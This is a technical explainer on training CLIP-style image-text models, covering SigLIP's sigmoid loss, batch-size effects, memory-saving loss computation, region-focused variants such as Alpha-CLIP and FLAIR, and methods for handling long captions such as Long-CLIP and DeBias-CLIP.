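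| Bias at the start | Probability of a match, every pair | Upward push from the matching text | Total downward push from the other texts | Loss per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16,384 | 22,713 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

The "push" is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the score. Without the bias, the first updates would do almost nothing except lower all the scores. A bias of −10 starts each pair at a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 32,768, so the matched pairs affect training from the first step.

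The sign of b above follows the paper's pseudocode. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which makes the score t·s − b. Starting that version at b = −10 would give every pair a score of +10, and the loss per image would be about 328,000.

The bias matters less in practice than the table suggests. In short runs with batches of about 8,000, Zhai and colleagues got 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a bias starting at −10, 62.0% with no bias, and 61.7% with a bias starting at 0. Accuracy was much lower, at 53.7%, only when they started with b = 0 and t = 1.

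With a ViT-B/16 and the same number of patches, the released SigLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and CLIP scored 68.3%. Little of this difference comes from the sigmoid loss. When Zhai and colleagues trained both losses on the same 9 billion pairs with batches of about 32,000, the sigmoid loss scored 73.4% and softmax 72.9%. The released SigLIP models were also trained on Google's own dataset, WebLI, and processed 40 billion pairs during training, about three times as many as CLIP.

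The sigmoid loss held up better than the softmax loss when the training data was bad. When Zhai and colleagues replaced some images with noise, replaced some texts with random tokens, or shuffled some pairings, the sigmoid models stayed ahead of the softmax models in every case. This robustness is useful for web data, where many captions don't describe their pictures.

### One threshold for the whole dataset

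The probability SigLIP assigns to an image-caption pair doesn't depend on the other candidate captions. It is above 50% whenever the pair's cosine similarity is above −b/t, a threshold that is the same for every image. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, worked out what this implies for the trained embeddings.

They proved that, with a trainable scale t and bias b, the sigmoid loss can approach zero if a single threshold separates all the matched pairs from all the mismatched ones. This requires a number r (the "relative bias") and a positive margin m such that every matched pair has a similarity of at least r + m and every mismatched pair at most r − m. Setting b = −t·r then gives every matched pair a score of at least t·m and every mismatched pair at most −t·m. Each term of the loss is therefore at most log(1 + e^(−tm)), which shrinks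 towards zero as t grows.

The softmax loss is less strict, because each image can have its own threshold. Suppose image A has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with a wrong one, while image B has 0.20 with its own and 0.10 with a wrong one. Each image's own caption scores higher than the wrong one, so a large logit scale brings the image-to-text softmax loss close to zero. The sigmoid loss can't get close to zero, because it uses one threshold for all pairs and B's correct caption scores lower than A's wrong one.

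Real datasets can't meet the sigmoid condition exactly. If two photographs have the same caption, both copies of the caption have the same embedding. Each photograph is then as similar to the other's copy, which the loss counts as a mismatch, as it is to its own. But Bangachev and colleagues found that a released SigLIP model came close to separating matched from mismatched pairs on ImageNet. Their theory also assumes encoders flexible enough to produce any arrangement of vectors, so it describes which arrangements give a low loss but can't predict how well a particular model will learn them.

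Based on the theory, they suggested learning r directly instead of b. They found that the usual training with b tended to settle at a relative bias of zero, which rules out many other solutions. Learning r improved training on synthetic data, but they didn't train a full image-text model this way.

### Exchanging blocks between devices

Since each pair is a separate term in the sigmoid loss, a device can compute some of the terms, add them up, and discard the similarities. Zhai and colleagues used this to avoid gathering all the embeddings in one place. Each device first compares its own images with its own texts, which covers all of its matched pairs. In each later round, it passes the texts it holds to the next device, receives another set from the previous one, compares its images with those, and adds the result to its running total. With N devices, every image has been compared with every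 text after N rounds, and the devices then add up their totals.

At any moment, each device holds only a (B/N)×(B/N) block of similarities. In the example with two GPUs and four pairs, that is 4 similarities instead of 16. For a batch of 32,768 on 32 devices, the full matrix takes about 4.3 GB of memory, DisCo-CLIP's two matrices take 0.27 GB, and one block takes 0.004 GB.

The encoders still need memory, so the batch can't grow by the same factor. On four of Google's TPU v4 chips, the sigmoid loss allowed batches of 4,096 and the softmax loss 2,048. Zhai and colleagues could do more with four chips by freezing an already trained image encoder and training only the text encoder. They reached 79.7% on ImageNet in one day, and 84.5% in two days with a larger image encoder. These times don't include training the image encoder.

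Softmax turned out to work in blocks too. The only thing it needs from a whole row is the sum in the denominator, and a GPU can accumulate a sum piece by piece. Cheng and colleagues built a method called Inf-CL on this. It keeps one number l for each row, the logarithm of the sum so far. When the next block of the row gives a value l′, it updates

l ← l + log(1 + e^(l′ − l)).

The scores in the earlier CLIP row were 4.29, 2.86 and 3.57. If the first block contains the first two, l is log(72.7 + 17.4) = 4.50. The second block has l′ = 3.57, and the update gives 4.83, the logarithm of the full sum, 125.6. To compute the gradients, the GPU recalculates each block and uses the stored l to turn the block's scores into probabilities. Inf-CL also passes texts around a ring of GPUs and divides each GPU's block into smaller tiles, so that no GPU stores a whole block.

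For a ViT-L/14 on eight 80 GB GPUs, this greatly reduced the memory used by the loss:

| Batch size | Full matrix on every GPU | Split as in DisCo-CLIP | Inf-CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64k | 66.11 GB | 8.63 GB | 0.36 GB |
| 128k | out of memory | 33.64 GB | 0.72 GB |
| 256k | out of memory | out of memory | 1.45 GB |

Cheng and colleagues also kept most of the input data off the GPUs until it was needed, which let them run batches of about 4 million on 8 GPUs and 12 million on 32. Training was about as fast as with earlier methods, and each pass through the data took roughly 59 hours on 8 GPUs at any batch size. By late 2024, the sigmoid loss therefore kept little of its memory advantage, although it is still simpler to implement.

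### How large a batch is worth having

Most researchers expected larger batches to give better models, since each image then has more wrong captions to learn from. DisCo-CLIP's results mostly agree. Chen and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on subsets of LAION data, keeping the number of pairs seen the same for each batch size, and measured accuracy on ImageNet:

| Batch size | 100M pairs, 16 passes | 400M pairs, 4 passes | 400M pairs, 8 passes | 400M pairs, 32 passes |
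|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 50.95% | 54.36% | 58.38% | not reported |
| 32,768 | 51.64% | 55.52% | 59.69% | 63.2% |
| 65,536 | 51.91% | 55.50% | 59.96% | 64.3% |

Increasing the batch size from 16,384 to 32,768 helped in every case. Doubling it again helped by 0.3 points at most, except in the longest run, where it added 1.1. When Zhai and colleagues repeated one of their own training runs five times, the standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.2 points, so gains of 0.3 points from single runs are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues also raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which could explain part of the improvement.

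Zhai and colleagues tested a much wider range. These are their ImageNet results for a ViT-B/16 after 9 billion pairs, with the approximate number of updates to the weights:

| Batch size | Sigmoid | Softmax | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 68.4% | 66.6% | 2,200,000 |
| 8k | 70.6% | 69.4% | 1,100,000 |
| 16k | 72.3% | 71.7% | 550,000 |
| 32k | 73.4% | 72.9% | 275,000 |
| 98k | 73.0% | 73.2% | 92,000 |
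| 307k | 71.6% | 72.6% | 29,000 |

The sigmoid loss did best at a batch size of 32k and softmax at 98k, and both got worse at 307k. The difference between the peaks means little, since softmax gained only 0.3 points between 32k and 98k, and it also peaked at 32k when trained on 3 billion pairs instead of 9 billion. The two papers are fairly consistent, as both found large gains up to batches of about 32,000 pairs and small or uncertain ones after that.

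Part of the decline at very large batches comes from making too few updates. In runs with a frozen image encoder, the sigmoid loss scored 81.9% after 450 million pairs with batches of 32k, but only 72.8% with batches of 256k, which allowed about 1,700 updates. After 18 billion pairs, larger batches no longer hurt the score but barely improved it. Batches of 32k scored 84.6%, and batches of 256k and one million both scored 84.7%.

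Too few updates can't fully explain why larger batches can do worse. Zhai and colleagues trained multilingual models on 30 billion pairs in over 100 languages. When they raised the batch size from 32k to 240k, average recall at 1 (the share of queries for which the right item comes first) in text-to-image retrieval across 36 languages fell from 34.9% to 32.7%, and for Chinese it fell from 32.5% to 23.7%. They had expected large batches to help, because each batch would contain more wrong captions in the same language. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, and the 240k model still received over 120,000 updates.

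Another of their experiments suggests why larger batches stop helping. They trained with batches of 16k but ignored most of the mismatched pairs. Keeping only the easiest pairs didn't work at all, keeping a random selection reduced accuracy, and keeping only the hardest almost preserved it. As with softmax at a high logit scale, the model learns mostly from the few wrong captions that nearly fit the picture. A larger batch contains more of these, but most of the captions it adds are ones the model can already rule out.

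Inf-CL made it possible to test the softmax loss at even larger batch sizes. With a frozen image encoder and 280 million pairs, Cheng and colleagues got 74.93% at a batch size of 64k, 75.12% at 256k and 73.58% at 1,024k. They kept the learning rate fixed and made only about 2,000 updates at the largest size, so the last result wasn't a fair test of a million-pair batch. They also found that the best batch size grew with the dataset, from 32k for about 12 million pairs to 256k for LAION-400M.

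There is no evidence yet that anyone needs the 12-million-pair batches that Inf-CL allows. At that size, CLIP's training run would take about 1,000 updates instead of 390,000.

### Getting by with small batches

For anyone with only a few GPUs, the more pressing problem is that accuracy drops with small batches, which the sigmoid loss only partly prevents. After training on 3 billion pairs, SigLIP scored 51.5% and softmax 47.7% with batches of 512, while both scored 69.9% with batches of 32k.

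One cause is a bias in the softmax gradient. Ideally the loss would compare each image with every text in the dataset. The gradient for an image would then involve dividing by a total over all those texts, but a batch gives only a rough estimate of that total. Dividing by an estimate that is right on average can still give a result that is wrong on average. Suppose the true total is 2 and the estimate is 1 half the time and 3 the other half. The average of 1/1 and 1/3 is about 0.67, but the correct value is 0.5. Larger batches reduce this error because their estimates vary less.

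*FastCLIP* (Wei, Ye and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by storing a running estimate, a single number, for each image and each text in the dataset. Whenever a pair appears in a batch, the method replaces each stored number u with (1 − γ)u + γg, where g is the new estimate from the batch. The weight γ starts at 1, when old estimates are useless because the encoders are changing quickly, and decreases during training. FastCLIP also reduces communication between GPUs, which exchange these numbers instead of whole vectors in one step of the gradient calculation.

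FastCLIP reached 64.49% on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 trained on 8 H100 GPUs, using 315 million pairs and batches of 5,120. OpenCLIP, the standard open implementation of CLIP training, reached 62.90% in the same setting. An earlier OpenCLIP run with 400 million pairs and batches of 33,792 had scored 67.00%. FastCLIP closed about 40% of the gap between the two OpenCLIP runs, and some of the remainder is probably due to the smaller dataset.

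The stored estimates also go out of date. With 315 million pairs and batches of 5,120, about 61,000 updates pass before the same pair comes up again. Wei, Lin and Yang (2025), in *NeuCLIP*, note that the resulting error grows with the ratio of dataset size to batch size, so the method does worst on large datasets with small batches, where people would want to use it. They replaced the stored list with a small network that predicts the logarithm of the total from an embedding. This network trains alongside the encoders, so each update can adjust its predictions for all pairs as the encoders change. They report better results than FastCLIP on datasets ranging from millions to billions of pairs.

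Changing the objective can also make training less dependent on batch size. *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds a classification loss that doesn't use other pairs in the batch, and its accuracy falls less than CLIP's as the batch shrinks from 32K to 1K. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) uses no negative pairs and keeps the embeddings spread out with a separate term. Its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed with batch size, whereas CLIP's improved with larger batches at the same amount of computation.

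Poor results attributed to small batches can also come from a badly chosen temperature. An earlier study had found that further contrastive training made a finished CLIP model worse, even with batches of 2,048, and attributed this to a shortage of negative pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) repeated this kind of training on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 with the temperature set to 0.01, the value CLIP had reached in its original training. Zero-shot accuracy then improved at every batch size from 128 to 2,048. This result applies to models that have already learned from huge batches, and doesn't mean that batches of 128 are enough to train CLIP from scratch.

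## Making the model attend to a chosen region, from 2021

CLIP represents a whole picture with one fixed-length vector. Training rewards only a match between this vector and the caption, and web captions leave most of a picture unmentioned. A 28×28-pixel object covers 4 of the 256 patches in a 224×224-pixel picture, so it usually has little effect on the vector, which mostly describes the rest of the picture.

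### Cropping, masking and drawing on the picture

The obvious way to make CLIP attend to a region is to crop the image to it. *RegionCLIP* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a simple object detector that cropped each candidate box, ran CLIP on the crop and chose the most similar class name. CLIP got about 60% right on ImageNet but only 19% on LVIS, a detection dataset with a similar number of classes, even when given the correct boxes. Some of that drop is probably because LVIS objects are harder to recognise, since ImageNet photographs mostly show one prominent object. But cropping also removes surroundings that help to identify an object. It was also slow, because encoding every crop separately took a few seconds per image.

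RegionCLIP instead retrains the image encoder on pairs of boxes and texts. Nobody had such pairs in large numbers, so Zhong and colleagues made them with CLIP itself:

1. They extracted 4,764 object names from captions and put each into a template such as "a photo of a kite".
2. A separate network proposed about 100 boxes per picture.
3. The image encoder processed the full picture once, and an operation called RoIAlign pooled the part of its feature map inside each box. These features can still include some of the surroundings.
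4. A copy of the original CLIP chose the most similar name for each box.

The new encoder then learned to match each box to its chosen name, using a contrastive loss, and to reproduce the original CLIP's probabilities over all the names. It also kept training on whole images with their captions.

The retrained encoder was mainly useful as a starting point for a detector. Zhong and colleagues trained detectors on 48 labelled categories from COCO and tested them on 17 others. Average precision (a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects) on the new categories was 14.2 for the detector that started from CLIP and 31.4 for the one that started from RegionCLIP. Without detector training, and with the correct boxes supplied, RegionCLIP improved on CLIP only slightly, from 58.3 to 61.4. The labels limit the method because CLIP's mistakes about boxes become training data, and because the labels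 name only objects, not attributes or relationships.

Masking keeps the object where it is and paints over everything else. *Alpha-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on accuracy with CLIP ViT-L/14, using objects from COCO cropped loosely enough to leave some background. The model classified 67.7% of them correctly with the background intact and 54.4% with a plain colour in its place.

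A third option is to leave the picture whole and draw on it. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, drew a thin red circle around the part they were asking about. In one test, CLIP had to match the names of a bird's body parts to points in the photograph. Accuracy was 58.2% with circles, 25.5% with crops and 8.2% with guessing.

CLIP presumably learned to respond to drawn marks from annotated pictures on the web, though these are very rare. Shtedritski and colleagues used a classifier to search 6 million images from YFCC15M, then checked the top 10,000 by hand and found 70 with drawn marks, about 0.001% of the 6 million. Only the larger models learned the response reliably. The small ViT-B/32 scored 19.1% on the bird test.

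Because the circle is part of the picture, it can also change how CLIP classifies the person inside it. When Shtedritski and colleagues circled people in COCO photographs, the share that their largest ViT labelled "criminal", "thief" or "suspicious person" rose from 29.8% to 47.9%. They suspect that CLIP's training data included police footage and missing-person notices with circled faces.

### Alpha-CLIP's fourth channel

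Alpha-CLIP puts the mark in a separate input, so the colours of the picture don't change. Image files often have a fourth "alpha" channel for transparency alongside red, green and blue. Sun and colleagues used the alpha channel to mark the region of interest, with 1 for pixels inside it and 0 for those outside.

Next to the convolution that turns each patch's colours into a vector, Alpha-CLIP adds a second one for the alpha channel and sums the two outputs. For patch p the result is

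zₚ = W xₚ + Wα aₚ,

where xₚ holds the patch's 588 colour values (14 × 14 × 3) and aₚ its 196 alpha values. All of Wα starts at zero, so at first the mask has no effect and the model gives exactly CLIP's output. The weights can still learn, because their gradient depends on aₚ and on the gradient of zₚ, neither of which is zero just because Wα is.

Sun and colleagues trained the whole image encoder, with a learning rate 100 times higher for the new convolution than for the other layers. They kept the text encoder frozen, so the image embeddings had to remain compatible with CLIP's existing text embeddings. This compatibility lets Alpha-CLIP replace CLIP in systems already built for CLIP.

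In a tenth of the training samples, the alpha channel was 1 everywhere and the text was the caption of the whole image, which was meant to preserve CLIP's ability to describe whole pictures. Including a small proportion of these whole-image samples made little difference to the score. With masks supplied at test time, ViT-B/16 scored 68.1% when trained without them, 68.3% when they made up a tenth of the training samples, and 64.0% when they made up all of them.

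Most of the training regions came from GRIT, a dataset in which other models had linked phrases to boxes in 20 million images. Sun and colleagues turned each box into a mask with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects, and kept GRIT's phrases as the text.

The second source was ImageNet. SAM generated masks, CLIP scored how well each cut-out object matched the image's class label, and the team kept the 460,000 highest-scoring objects. They placed each object on a white background, captioned it with BLIP-2, and combined the caption with the class label. The ImageNet-S results below come from a model trained only on the GRIT data.

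ImageNet-S covers 919 ImageNet classes and comes with a mask of the labelled object in each picture. Accuracy for ViT-L/14 depended on what the alpha channel contained:

| Model | Region marked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 73.48% |
| Alpha-CLIP | whole image | 73.37% |
| Alpha-CLIP | box around the object | 75.62% |
| Alpha-CLIP | exact mask of the object | 77.41% |

The masks are the dataset's ground-truth annotations of where the object is, so the 3.9-point gain measures how well Alpha-CLIP uses a correct hint. The second row suggests that without a hint it classifies no better than CLIP. In practice a person or another model has to supply the region, and a rough box gives only a little over half of the gain.

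Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary CLIP on GRIT without the alpha channel, and its accuracy rose by only 0.04 points, so the extra training data doesn't explain the improvement. MaskCLIP, which needs no training, came close to Alpha-CLIP with 77.04%. As they adapted it, the class token attends only to patches inside the mask in the last layer. Most of the benefit on this test therefore comes from having the mask. Alpha-CLIP's practical advantage is that the mask affects every patch vector, and many chatbots and image generators use those vectors instead of the class token.

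With the background intact, a ViT-L/14 trained only on GRIT scored 67.4% on the COCO objects, slightly below CLIP's 67.7%. Adding the ImageNet cut-outs to the training data raised the score to 77.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute this gain to ImageNet's detailed human labels, so it is weaker evidence for the alpha channel itself.

A more demanding test is to find the object that a phrase such as "fourth dog from the right" refers to. A detector proposes boxes, the system highlights each in turn, and the highest similarity to the phrase wins. The answer counts as correct if the overlap with the true box is more than half of the two boxes' combined area. ReCLIP, an earlier system, crops each box and then applies hand-written rules for relations such as "left" and "bigger". The last column is the average over all eight test splits of three datasets:

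| Method | RefCOCO, people | RefCOCO, other objects | RefCOCOg test | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops alone | 43.5% | 39.0% | 57.2% | 47.6% |
| ReCLIP | 46.1% | 47.1% | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Red circle | 58.6% | 39.9% | 58.9% | 53.9% |
| Alpha-CLIP | 61.1% | 50.3% | 62.0% | 56.9% |

Red circles worked well for people but hardly better than crops for other things, while Alpha-CLIP improved on crops for both. Alpha-CLIP also scored higher than the circles, but the results are not directly comparable because Sun and colleagues put Alpha-CLIP into the ReCLIP system, while the red-circle team used a different pair of image encoders and none of ReCLIP's rules.

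Alpha-CLIP can mark only one region at a time, so it can't represent how two objects relate. It also can't properly give a region partial emphasis, because the alpha channel accepts any value from 0 to 1 but training used only 0 and 1. Small objects remain difficult because the input resolution is low.

### Using the text to select patches

Often nobody has marked a region, but the text itself indicates where to look. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *FLAIR*, used the caption to decide which patches count. If t is the caption's embedding and xₚ a patch vector, each patch gets a weight

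wₚ = softmaxₚ( (t W_q) · (xₚ W_k) / √d ),

where W_q and W_k are learned matrices and d is the vector length. The image embedding is the weighted sum of the patches, after another learned matrix. "A red truck" and "a worker in a helmet" therefore produce different embeddings of the same photograph. FLAIR also adds an all-zero patch, which can take the weight when a caption fits nothing in the picture.

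The choice of mismatched pairs matters. Suppose the model pools image A using caption B. DreamLIP, an earlier model, compared the result with caption A and trained the two to differ. The model can do this without using the image, by checking whether the caption used for pooling is also the one in the comparison. FLAIR instead compares the result with caption B. Because pooling and comparison then use the same caption, the model can detect the mismatch only by using the image.

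Xiao and colleagues tested how well each model located objects by labelling every image patch with the most similar class name and measuring the overlap with the true regions. After training on the same 30 million images, FLAIR averaged 25.8% overlap across five datasets and DreamLIP 0.7%. OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion pairs, averaged 13.9%. FLAIR also ranked the correct Flickr30k photograph first for 81.1% of captions (recall at 1), against 75.6% for a SigLIP model trained on 10 billion samples.

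FLAIR's accuracy on ImageNet was only 56.6%, compared with 70.2% for OpenCLIP. The small training set is probably the reason, since an ordinary CLIP trained on the same 30 million pictures scored 50.0%. A more fundamental drawback is that search takes more computation, because FLAIR has to pool the patches of every photograph again for each new query, while CLIP stores one vector per photograph and compares it with any query by a dot product.

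### Boxes and near-miss descriptions

The next models need no mask from the user, but they do need boxes during training. In *FG-CLIP 2*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) built on their earlier FG-CLIP, which learned from 40 million boxes with written descriptions. Like RegionCLIP, both models pool the patches in a box with RoIAlign and match the result to the box's description.

They also train on "hard negatives", which are descriptions with one detail changed, such as a colour, a number or an action. For each box, the model has to score the true description above ten altered ones. FG-CLIP 2 adds a loss that involves only text. It pushes each description's embedding away from those of the ten most similar descriptions in the batch, ignoring near-duplicates with a similarity above 0.95. Another new loss trains the model to score the true description higher than an altered one by a margin,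 which is updated throughout training.

FG-OVD, the main test of such details, has the same format. It supplies a box, one correct description and ten altered ones, so random guessing is right 9.1% of the time. On its hardest part, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 scores 12.0%, little better than chance. SigLIP 2, whose training included a localisation objective, scores 24.9%, and FG-CLIP 2, which started from SigLIP 2's weights, scores 52.3%.

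FG-CLIP 2 was trained on questions of almost exactly this kind, so the result may overstate how well it recognizes detail in general. Its accuracy at naming the objects in COCO boxes is better evidence, at 74.9% against 53.4% for SigLIP 2. Accuracy was 62.7% without the two new losses, so they account for more than half of that gain, but they made almost no difference on FG-OVD.

Xie and colleagues say that this doesn't reduce ordinary recognition accuracy, but that is true only of the larger models. With ViT-B/16, FG-CLIP 2 scored 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 81.2% for SigLIP 2. At the next size up, FG-CLIP 2 scored 83.0% and SigLIP 2 scored 83.1%. At the largest size, FG-CLIP 2 was slightly ahead.

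### Learning from phrases without boxes

In *β-CLIP*, Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same kind of detail from long captions alone. They fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on 1.2 million pictures with machine-written descriptions. For each picture they used the full caption, 5 of its sentences and 30 short phrases. As in FLAIR, the model uses each of these 36 texts to select patches and produce a separate image embedding. It does this only in training. Afterwards β-CLIP works like ordinary CLIP, with one stored vector per picture.

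The 36 texts for a picture overlap, so a contrastive loss that treats them as mismatches would be misleading. "A dog's nose" and "a dog lying on the grass", for example, may describe the same picture. In the softmax version of the loss, an embedding's own text gets a target weight of 1, the other 35 texts from that picture get β, and texts from other pictures get 0. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the embedding's own text gets 1/(1 + 35 × 0.5), or 5.4%, and each of the other 35 gets 2.7%. On the hard part of FG-OVD, the model scored 30.9% with β = 0.5 and 3.6% with β = 0, which is worse than guessing.

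The table shows results on the hard part of FG-OVD for models that use a ViT-B/16:

| Model | Trained with boxes | Trained with hard negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | no | 12.0% |
| FLAIR | no | no | 13.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on the long captions | no | no | 22.0% |
| FG-CLIP without hard negatives | yes | no | 24.5% |
| β-CLIP, softmax version | no | no | 30.9% |
| FG-CLIP | yes | yes | 46.1% |
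| FG-CLIP 2 | yes | yes | 52.3% |

Boxes seem to matter less here than hard negatives, the near-miss descriptions that nearly doubled FG-CLIP's score. β-CLIP did better than the version of FG-CLIP that had boxes but no hard negatives. However, just over half of β-CLIP's improvement over CLIP came from the long captions, since ordinary fine-tuning on them reached 22.0%.

Zohra and colleagues also trained a version with a sigmoid loss, which treats all texts from the same picture as matches but gives the indirect ones less weight. It scored only 20.1% on the hard part of FG-OVD, but it did better than the softmax version with whole captions. On Urban-1k, a test with long descriptions of similar street scenes, it found the right picture 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the softmax version. The paper's abstract reports both 30.9% and 91.8%, but no single model achieved both scores.

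The softmax version also became worse at choosing the right short caption for a picture. Recall at 1 fell from CLIP's 52.5% to 46.0% on COCO and from 81.9% to 73.2% on Flickr30k. Zohra and colleagues describe CLIP's performance on these tests as largely preserved, which is true of the sigmoid version (54.0% and 83.4%) but not of the softmax version.

Larger batches usually help CLIP, up to about 32,000 pairs, but they made β-CLIP worse at details. Raising the batch size from 2,048 to 3,584 lowered the softmax version's score on the hard part of FG-OVD from 30.9% to 28.3%, and the sigmoid version's from 20.1% to 14.8%. The β-CLIP team suspects that the extra images make it more important to tell whole images apart than to match phrases to the right patches.

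## Reading long captions, from 2024

CLIP's text encoder has a limit of 77 tokens, and ordinary CLIP code cuts off anything beyond it. Zohra and colleagues trained β-CLIP on detailed machine-written captions, which run to about 170 tokens. To fit these captions, they used the method from *Long-CLIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which extends the limit to 248 tokens without training a new model from scratch.

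### How much of a caption CLIP uses

Zhang and colleagues first measured how many of its 77 tokens CLIP can use. They collected 200 photographs of similar busy streets, had GPT-4V write a description of about 100 words for each, and corrected the descriptions by hand. They then tested retrieval with longer and longer pieces of each description. CLIP's recall at 1 (R@1) grew only slowly once the text passed 20 tokens. A model that could use all of the text should keep improving, because each added detail helps tell one street from another.

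The likely cause is that web captions are mostly short, so CLIP's position embeddings for later tokens got little training. The text encoder adds a learned position embedding to each token, with a different vector for each of the 77 positions. Training adjusts a position's vector only when a caption is long enough to reach it, because the end marker can't attend to the empty positions after it. A caption of 12 tokens, plus the two markers, therefore trains only the first 14 vectors.

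Twenty tokens is not a sharp limit, though. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval using only the first sentence of each caption with retrieval using the first two, which together average about 50 tokens. On Urban-1k, a larger version of the street test, adding the second sentence raised CLIP's image-to-text R@1 by 21.5 points. They also put copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of the two sentences. This didn't change the information in the caption, but R@1 fell for every model they tried. For the SigLIP models, it fell a lot with only one or two copies.

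### Stretching the later positions

Long-CLIP keeps the first 20 position embeddings as they are and spreads the other 57 over four times as many positions, which gives 20 + 57 × 4 = 248. For a new position p above 20, the corresponding old position is

q = 20 + (p − 20)/4.

If q isn't a whole number, the new vector is a weighted average of the two nearest old ones. New position 30, for example, corresponds to 22.5, so it gets the average of old vectors 22 and 23. (The formula printed in the paper divides p itself by four. That would place new position 21 between old positions 5 and 6, which doesn't match the paper's own description.)

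The usual method is to stretch all the positions equally. With a factor of three, new position 10 would get a vector interpolated between the vectors for old positions 3 and 4. This disturbs the positions that CLIP had learned well.

Stretching makes room for long captions, but the model still has to learn to use them. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 1 million pictures from ShareGPT4V, a dataset with long machine-written captions. One pass through the data took 15 minutes on 8 GPUs.

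Training only on long captions creates a new problem, because the image embedding has to cover every detail and then fits short captions less well. Long-CLIP therefore trains on two matches for each picture:

1. It matches the full image embedding to the long caption.
2. It matches a simplified image embedding to a short caption, which is the first sentence of the long one.

Long-CLIP simplifies the image embeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. It keeps the 32 strongest directions and rebuilds each embedding from those alone. Training matches the short caption to this rebuilt embedding, which pushes the main content of the picture into the strongest directions and leaves the details to the weaker ones.

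The table compares Long-CLIP with naive fine-tuning, which stretches all positions threefold and trains only on long captions. All three models use a ViT-B/16, and the retrieval scores are R@1. Urban-200 is the original set of 200 street scenes.

| Test | CLIP | Naive fine-tuning | Long-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 68.4% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| COCO, image to text | 51.8% | 37.4% | 57.6% |
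| COCO, text to image | 32.7% | 21.8% | 40.4% |
| Flickr30k (all 30,000 pictures), text to image | 24.7% | 17.9% | 34.1% |
| Urban-200, text to image | 46.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |

The paper's introduction says that naive fine-tuning lowers scores by 13.1 points on ImageNet and 14.4 on COCO text-to-image retrieval. The results tables show losses of 13.3 and 10.9, and 14.4 is the loss on image-to-text retrieval. The paper also gives the gain on long captions as about 20% in one place and 25% in another. The gain depends heavily on the test. This model gained 33 points on Urban-200 but only 14 on text-to-image retrieval with held-out ShareGPT4V captions.

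Naive fine-tuning did almost as well as Long-CLIP on the long captions. Long-CLIP's two additions mainly protect performance on short text, and most of that protection comes from keeping the first 20 positions. This step alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 55.1% to 65.6%, while matching the principal components alone raised it to 58.8%. Together they reached 66.8%, still 1.6 points below CLIP. With the larger ViT-L/14, the loss was 2.0 points. Zhang and colleagues report no loss in classification, but this is true only of the average over five datasets.

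One variant of Long-CLIP dropped the principal components and instead penalised the text encoder whenever its embeddings of short captions moved away from the original CLIP's. It performed about as well as Long-CLIP overall. It matched Long-CLIP on ImageNet and scored 80.0% on Urban-200, one point (two pictures) higher, but did worse on CIFAR-100 and Flickr30k.

Because Long-CLIP's embeddings stay close to CLIP's, its text encoder can replace CLIP's in the image generator Stable Diffusion without retraining. The generator can then follow prompts longer than 77 tokens, although the paper supports this only with example pictures.

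### The shortcut in the first sentence

Long captions usually start with a summary of the whole picture and then go into detail. Every text that Long-CLIP trains on, long or short, therefore begins with the summary. Lavoie and colleagues argue that this gives the model a shortcut. If the summary is enough to pick out the right picture in a batch, training does little to make the model learn from the rest of the caption.

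They tested this on DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed human-written descriptions. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of each caption lowered Long-CLIP's text-to-image R@1 by 9.7 points, and removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1. The swap is better evidence of a bias towards early positions, because removing the first sentence also removes the useful information in its summary. Some of the 9.7-point drop may still have another cause, since a reordered description can refer to things it hasn't introduced yet.

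The bias predates training on long captions. When Lavoie and colleagues cut the DOCCI captions to two sentences and swapped the sentences, SigLIP 2 lost 8.5 points of image-to-text R@1, which cancelled out the gain from including the second sentence. OpenAI's CLIP was less sensitive, and swapping the sentences on Urban-1k changed its scores by about a point.

Their model, DeBias-CLIP, keeps Long-CLIP's stretched positions and still trains on the full long caption. It replaces the short caption with a different text, made in three steps:

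1. Drop the summary sentence.
2. Pick a random number of the remaining sentences and put them in random order.
3. Move a random share of the padding (the filler tokens that normally follow a text) to just after the start marker.

The third step matters because the new text is usually short. Without padding in front, a text of 40 tokens would train only the first 42 of the 248 positions. The padding shifts the text so that it trains later positions too.

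Lavoie and colleagues added these steps one at a time to Long-CLIP with a ViT-B/16. The table shows text-to-image R@1, with short captions in the first two columns and long ones in the others:

| Training | COCO | Flickr30k | Urban-1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP, one pass through the data | 40.4% | 34.1% | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| Long-CLIP, three passes | 40.6% | 33.9% | 82.7% | 75.2% |
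| and without the summary | 42.2% | 35.7% | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| and with sampled sentences | 41.9% | 35.8% | 92.5% | 80.8% |
| and with padding in front | 43.0% | 36.6% | 93.0% | 79.7% |

Dropping the summary accounts for nearly all of the improvement on long captions that longer training doesn't explain. Sampling by itself made almost no difference. Adding the padding raised scores on short captions by about a point and lowered them on DOCCI by about a point.

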